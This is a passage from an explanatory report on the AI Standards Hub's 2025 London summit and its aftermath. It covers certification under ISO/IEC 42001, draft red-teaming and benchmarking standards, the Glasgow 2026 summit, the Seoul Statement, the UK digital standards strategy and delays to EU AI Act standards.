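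The AI Standards Hub's programme gives no subject for two of the morning's sessions. The speakers at one were Kit Kitamura of Japan's safety institute, Naying Hu of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ziosi and Ostmann. The speakers at the other were Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, Adam Leon Smith, Lauriane Aufrant, the language researcher Maria Liakata and the Turing Institute's Rosamund Powell.

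Some of their other work relates directly to standards. Japan's institute had published a guide to red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave in harmful or faulty ways, and an ISO project later drew on it. Anderljung was the lead author of a 2023 paper from which Ziosi and colleagues took their definition of frontier AI.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists CAICT among five Chinese counterparts to the safety institutes. China does not belong to the institutes' international network. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the UK, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Kenya. But China does take part in the ISO and IEC committee on AI, so Chinese and American experts can negotiate formal standards together. This makes formal standards more attractive, even though they take longer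 to develop.

### Environmental measurement and open models

The afternoon session on environmental impact covered how to measure the carbon emissions and water use of foundation models, and why common methods are necessary. Without them, one developer might count only the electricity for a model's final training run while another also counted failed runs, chip manufacture and years of use by customers. Their totals would not be comparable even if both were accurate. Arti Garg, who spoke in the session, chairs the working group for IEEE P7100, a planned standard on the environmental effects of AI.

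A session on open models followed, with speakers from Demos, the Mozilla Foundation, the Linux Foundation and Boundary Object Studio. Developers of open models let others download the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The planned topics were the disputed meaning of "open", common licence terms and "staged release", in which a developer widens access step by step. Standard definitions would help because a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it works only if users obey it or someone enforces it.

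### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

The summit closed with a panel on assurance, whose speakers included UKAS head Matt Gantley, Catherine Vigneron of CEN-CENELEC, Mark Bowden of Australia's industry department, and Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium. UKAS set up the consortium with the City of London and the TIC Council, a trade body for testing and certification companies. The consortium's members include accreditation bodies, certifiers, standards organisations and research institutes. In an article for UKAS, Smith says it promotes ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and wants countries to recognise one another's AI certificates. Many of its members would gain from a larger certification market, but mutual recognition would also spare companies repeated audits.

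Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service chatbot on an LLM that it licenses from a developer. To adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the retailer writes an AI policy, makes named managers responsible, assesses the chatbot's risks and records how it deals with them. A certifier reads the records, interviews staff and checks its findings against the standard's requirements. If the retailer meets them, it receives a certificate, and the certifier returns periodically to check that the management system still works.

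UKAS in turn checks the certifier against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for the competence and impartiality of organisations that certify management systems. Its assessors also watch the certifier's auditors at work. In September 2025, UKAS reported that seven certifiers were nearing the end of this process and twelve more were applying. One of the seven was BSI's certification business. BSI also represents the UK at ISO, so there is good reason for an independent body to check its impartiality.

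The chain gives the retailer's customers reason to believe that somebody is in charge of the chatbot, has thought about what could go wrong and reviews complaints. This matters because a company with no records may not notice a fault. But none of the three organisations has to find out how often the chatbot gives harmful or false answers.

If the retailer tried 300 typical questions and found no bad answers, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100,000 conversations a month, that could mean 1,000 bad answers. With only 50 questions, the limit would be about 6%. The retailer would also learn little about what a determined attacker could make the chatbot do, because attackers don't ask typical questions. An auditor could confirm that the retailer had planned the test, carried it out and acted on the result, and still not know whether 300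 questions were enough.

The developer may also replace the underlying LLM the following week, but the certificate would remain valid because it covers the retailer's management system, not a particular model. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees saw this as a reason to certify organisations, since a certificate for a constantly changing LLM might soon lose its value.

### Where testing standards stand in 2026

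Singapore proposed the most relevant project, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red-teaming text-to-text generative AI systems. Its editor is James Gealy of SaferAI, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026*. He was also the second author of the comparison of safety frameworks. MLCommons is contributing to the draft, and two other ISO/IEC testing standards already cite its benchmarks.

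The proposal, reproduced in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, describes current methods as fragmented and says that developers are asking for consistency. It cites the Japanese safety institute's guide and joint tests by the network of safety institutes. Roberts and Ziosi found this kind of connection between safety institutes and standards work lacking, although this example may owe a good deal to Singapore, where the same government agency deals with AI standards and helps run the safety institute.

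The draft is meant to guide testers on what to cover and how to document and interpret their results, but it will not set numerical requirements such as a minimum number of prompts. One retailer could follow it with 50 questions and another with 3,000. Its red-teaming guidance covers attacks through prompts but not others, such as tampering with training data. The focus on text is a more serious limit now that many models act as agents, which can run code and use other software. When the safety institutes' network met in Seoul in July 2026, its members were still discussing how to evaluate agents.

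In EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the Singaporean authorities called the project the first international standard of its kind. In mid-2026, however, ISO still listed it as under development, with a working group's draft. A technical specification ("TS") is a document that ISO can publish before experts agree fully enough for an ordinary standard. A broader part of the same series, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2* (2025), appeared in November 2025, but it gives an overview of testing for all kinds of AI systems. A technical report on benchmarking, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TR 42106*, reached the publication stage in early 2026.

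Other organisations have already begun to produce their own guidance and tests. In July 2026 the safety institutes' network completed its first guidance on good practice in evaluation, according to AISI. The same month, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities had begun to build a safety benchmark that would cover problems such as data leaks and false answers. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). These initiatives can respond to new risks sooner than ISO can, but they could leave developers with different tests in different countries.

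Certifiers are also moving beyond management systems. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reported in October that BSI's new services covered the performance of LLMs. The retailer could now pay for evidence about its chatbot as well as its paperwork, but until certifiers share a test method, good results from different certifiers may not mean the same thing.

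## What came of the summit?

The summit's direct products are two days of recordings, the text of Sheehan's speech and an article that Lamanauskas based on his talk. The AI Standards Hub's event page also has the agenda and the speakers' biographies, but no report, declaration or joint commitment. No joint declaration has been found elsewhere, although participants may have reached an unpublished agreement.

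The Hub's stated aims were alignment, knowledge-sharing and collaboration. It had not promised a declaration, and a conference can advance those aims without one. Progress on them is harder to check than whether signatories have kept a commitment, because an informal conversation that leads to a joint project usually leaves no public trace. The best evidence of any wider effect is therefore what participants and governments said and did next.

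### What a British and a Philippine official made of it

On 11 July 2025 Paul Gaskell, who leads DSIT's work on digital standards, told a panel at an ITU event in Geneva that the London summit had attracted people from over 40 countries. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025), he mentioned the summit and the Hub as part of Britain's answer to duplicated and fragmented standards. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* condenses his remarks into a quotation saying that the Hub and the summit demonstrate Britain's commitment to working with the ITU, ISO and the IEC. Gaskell was speaking for a government that funds the Hub, and he did not name any policy or standard that had changed because of the summit.

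Batapa-Sigue went further and drew up recommendations for the Philippines. She proposed a national AI governance council, an AI safety laboratory and a standards roadmap aligned with the frameworks of the OECD and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. She also wanted voluntary certification, more testing institutions and scholarships to train experts. This is the clearest case of a participant leaving the summit with a plan. However, her account doesn't report any decisions, and some of her ideas are so common in AI policy that she might have proposed them without attending.

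### The AI Standards Exchange Database

The database that Lamanauskas mentioned in London went live at the same Geneva event, with over 700 standards and technical reports. The project was under way before the summit. The ITU says it proposed the database with ISO and the IEC in New Delhi in October 2024, and that they aimed to set it up by 2025. They were responding to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement that called for an exchange of information about AI standards.

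Users can search by industry, application or the human activity that an AI system automates. The results include draft and published standards. At the launch, a search for health standards from the IEEE returned three. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said on the panel that the growing number of standards often confused governments and companies, and that some standards might overlap. A catalogue makes overlaps easier to find, but the standards bodies still have to agree on which text to drop.

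By June 2026, ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* had more than 870 entries, about a quarter more than at the launch. Some of the increase may come from older documents that standards bodies added late, so the increase is a poor measure of how fast they are writing new ones.

The Hub, which already had its own database, is a partner in the project. Bilel Jamoussi of the ITU told the Geneva panel that the two sides had been discussing how to avoid duplication. Some of those talks may have taken place in London, but nobody on the panel said so.

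### The second summit, in Glasgow

The AI Standards Hub held a second Global Summit in Glasgow and online on 16 and 17 March 2026. It lists slightly more speakers for that summit than for London, but only 12 of them spoke at both.

| | London, 2025 | Glasgow, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | Advancing AI governance through standards | Standards, measurement and assurance in practice |
| Outside partners | OECD, UN human rights office, Partnership on AI | The same three, plus The Data Lab and Responsible Ai UK |
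| Main subjects of the second day | Foundation models | Risk management, healthcare, transport, critical infrastructure |
| Listed speakers | 62 | 67 |
| Speakers from organisations based in Africa, Latin America or Asia | 9 | 2 |
| Foundation model developers under their own name | None | Google DeepMind |

The Data Lab is Scotland's innovation centre for data and AI, and Responsible Ai UK is a £31 million research programme.

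Measurement was one session among many in London and became part of the theme in Glasgow. White quotes Luis Aranda of the OECD in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* as saying that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good". Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards, was due to speak about shifting the focus from risk to the quality and performance of AI systems. That shift requires useful metrics for a very wide range of applications.

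The Dutch measurement institute VSL also took part. In VSL's *Metrology as a cornerstone for trustworthy AI*, its scientist Federica Gugole reports that people frequently asked how to know when an AI system is good enough. Gugole's answer is to keep testing the system instead of calibrating it once. Gugole has a point, since a company can hold a management certificate without knowing how often its chatbot fails. Measurement institutes naturally favour more measurement, though, and NPL had recently announced a Centre for AI Measurement to help companies develop and pilot assurance tools.

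More of the programme also went to organisations that use or test AI. Speakers came from AstraZeneca, Deloitte and Lloyd's Register, and one workshop examined what could prevent operators of critical infrastructure from following a new standard on AI security. Joslyn Barnhart, Google DeepMind's lead on frontier standards and governance, joined a panel on risk management with James Gealy, the editor of the ISO/IEC project on benchmarking and red teaming. Barnhart's job title suggests that DeepMind has assigned staff to standards work, though one speaker is weak evidence that developers now take part in it.

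The Glasgow summit was more practical than the London one, but also more British. Its only speakers from outside Europe and North America were Barbara Glover of the African Union's development agency and Wan Sie Lee of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. They made up about 3% of speakers, compared with 15% in London by the same method. Glasgow had no panel on global inclusion, and its session on human rights overlapped with the main workshop on assurance.

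UKAS, which accredits certifiers, had a larger role in Glasgow than in London, though its formal status in the Hub is unclear. It supplied one panellist in London. In Glasgow it joined the Hub's partners in welcoming the audience, and the programme listed it among the partner organisations on the closing panel. The Hub still describes itself as a partnership of the original three institutions, but it also profiles UKAS among the organisations behind it. UKAS's *AI Standards Hub Global Summit 2026* does not describe UKAS as a partner.

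### A poll on the demand for assurance

The Partnership on AI and NPL ran the assurance workshop and polled the audience on how to increase demand for independent assurance. Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency, through registers of AI uses and incident reporting. Insurance and legal protection for assured systems were less popular. 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field.

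These percentages cover only those who attended. The workshop was invitation-only and aimed at people who already worked on assurance or had an interest in it. Some of them sell assurance and would gain from a law requiring it. Companies that had never considered paying for an outside test were unlikely to attend, though their reasons would be the most useful to know. The organisers also chose the options, shortly after the Partnership on AI published a paper on why demand was low.

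Legislation led transparency by only about four people, 35 to 31. Even if the 76 respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 11 percentage points either way, so the poll could not have shown that legislation was more popular.

Assurance providers also told Pratt that they do most of their work before a system goes into use, and that monitoring afterwards is the service clients request least. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is probably more reliable than the audience's views on policy, because providers know what their customers buy. The low demand for monitoring is worrying because a chatbot that passes its tests in March may run on a different model by June.

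### The Seoul Statement

On 2 December 2025 ISO, the IEC and the ITU issued the Seoul Statement on AI at their International AI Standards Summit in South Korea. It was a joint declaration of the kind that London seems to have lacked. The three bodies committed themselves to:

- considering AI's social context as well as its technology when they develop standards
- deepening the understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other
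- strengthening an inclusive community to write and apply standards
- working with companies and governments on training

All of these were themes in London, but no source connects the statement with that summit. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) traces the series to New Delhi in 2024 and does not mention London. The article by Lamanauskas, published in April 2025, already gave the dates of the Seoul meeting and noted that the Global Digital Compact had called for AI standards that uphold safety, sustainability and human rights. The Compact is a simpler explanation for the overlap. The Hub did have a place on the main stage in Seoul, according to techUK (2025), the British technology trade association.

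The statement is less than a page long and sets no deadlines, targets or reporting duties. Its commitment on human rights is mainly to understand the subject better, which is much less than the due diligence procedure Hicks had proposed in July. GNI called the statement "an important first step" and said the task now was to turn it into concrete standards. About 270 people from 49 countries attended, fewer than the 300 from 65 countries that ISO had announced.

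The statement influenced the Hub's next summit, in Glasgow, where the first panel was about how standards bodies were carrying it out. In a later session there, the statement was confused with the results of the AI Seoul Summit, a separate meeting of governments in May 2024. The techUK article mistakenly places the Hub's March 2025 summit in Glasgow.

### Britain's Digital Standards Strategy

Gaskell had told the Geneva panel that Britain would publish a strategy on digital standards later in 2025. The UK government published the strategy, *Shaping Tomorrow*, on 17 June 2026. *Shaping Tomorrow* traces its origin to the Industrial Strategy of June 2025, which called for it, and mentions neither of the Hub's summits.

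The strategy covers AI, cybersecurity, telecommunications, quantum technologies, semiconductors and the internet. The government plans to train more British experts, help them win leading positions in standards bodies and build alliances with "like-minded" countries. It lists the Hub as one way to remove barriers to participation and promises to report publicly on progress each year. The strategy presents standards as a flexible alternative to regulation that can reduce red tape, whereas EU law uses them to specify legal duties.

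The strategy is more closely linked to Glasgow. According to the AI Standards Hub's *UK Digital Standards Summit*, DSIT scheduled its own first summit on digital standards for the afternoon of 17 March 2026, straight after the Hub's event and at the same venue. Lamanauskas and Jan Ellsberger of ETSI, who had both spoken in London, were on the programme for DSIT's summit. But the government had promised the strategy long before then.

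### The EU's postponed duties and unfinished standards

In London, Viola said that the AI Act depended on standards and suggested that parts of it could be simplified. Sixteen months later, the European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope gives the new date for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices as 2 August 2028.

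Viola's remark shows that the Commission was already considering changes in March 2025, but no source suggests that the summit prompted them. The documented reason is the lack of standards and other support. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) explains that the Commission originally proposed to start the high-risk duties only once these were in place. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which give companies certainty about when the duties begin, but the duties could still start before all the standards are ready.

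The deadline for the standards themselves had also slipped, from April 2025, set in the Commission's request of May 2023, to August 2026, set in a new request, according to the Council of the EU. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the formal vote on a draft if the earlier public consultation, known as the enquiry, had a positive result. The committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A valid objection might therefore not be addressed until a second edition, when companies were already using the first.

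The openness of the process remained in dispute until late 2026. On 25 November the European Ombudsman closed Corporate Europe Observatory's case and found no maladministration by the European Commission. The decision covers only the Commission's conduct, because the Ombudsman does not supervise CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard in support of the Act on 30 July 2026. EN 18286 sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the procedures and responsibilities through which a company controls its work. The Estonian standards body, EVS, describes it as one of the first in a set of standards that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

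Companies that follow EN 18286 can gain a presumption of conformity only after a legal review, not as soon as the standard is published, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The recruitment software developer can use EN 18286 now to organise its procedures, but it will need other standards for the details of managing risk.
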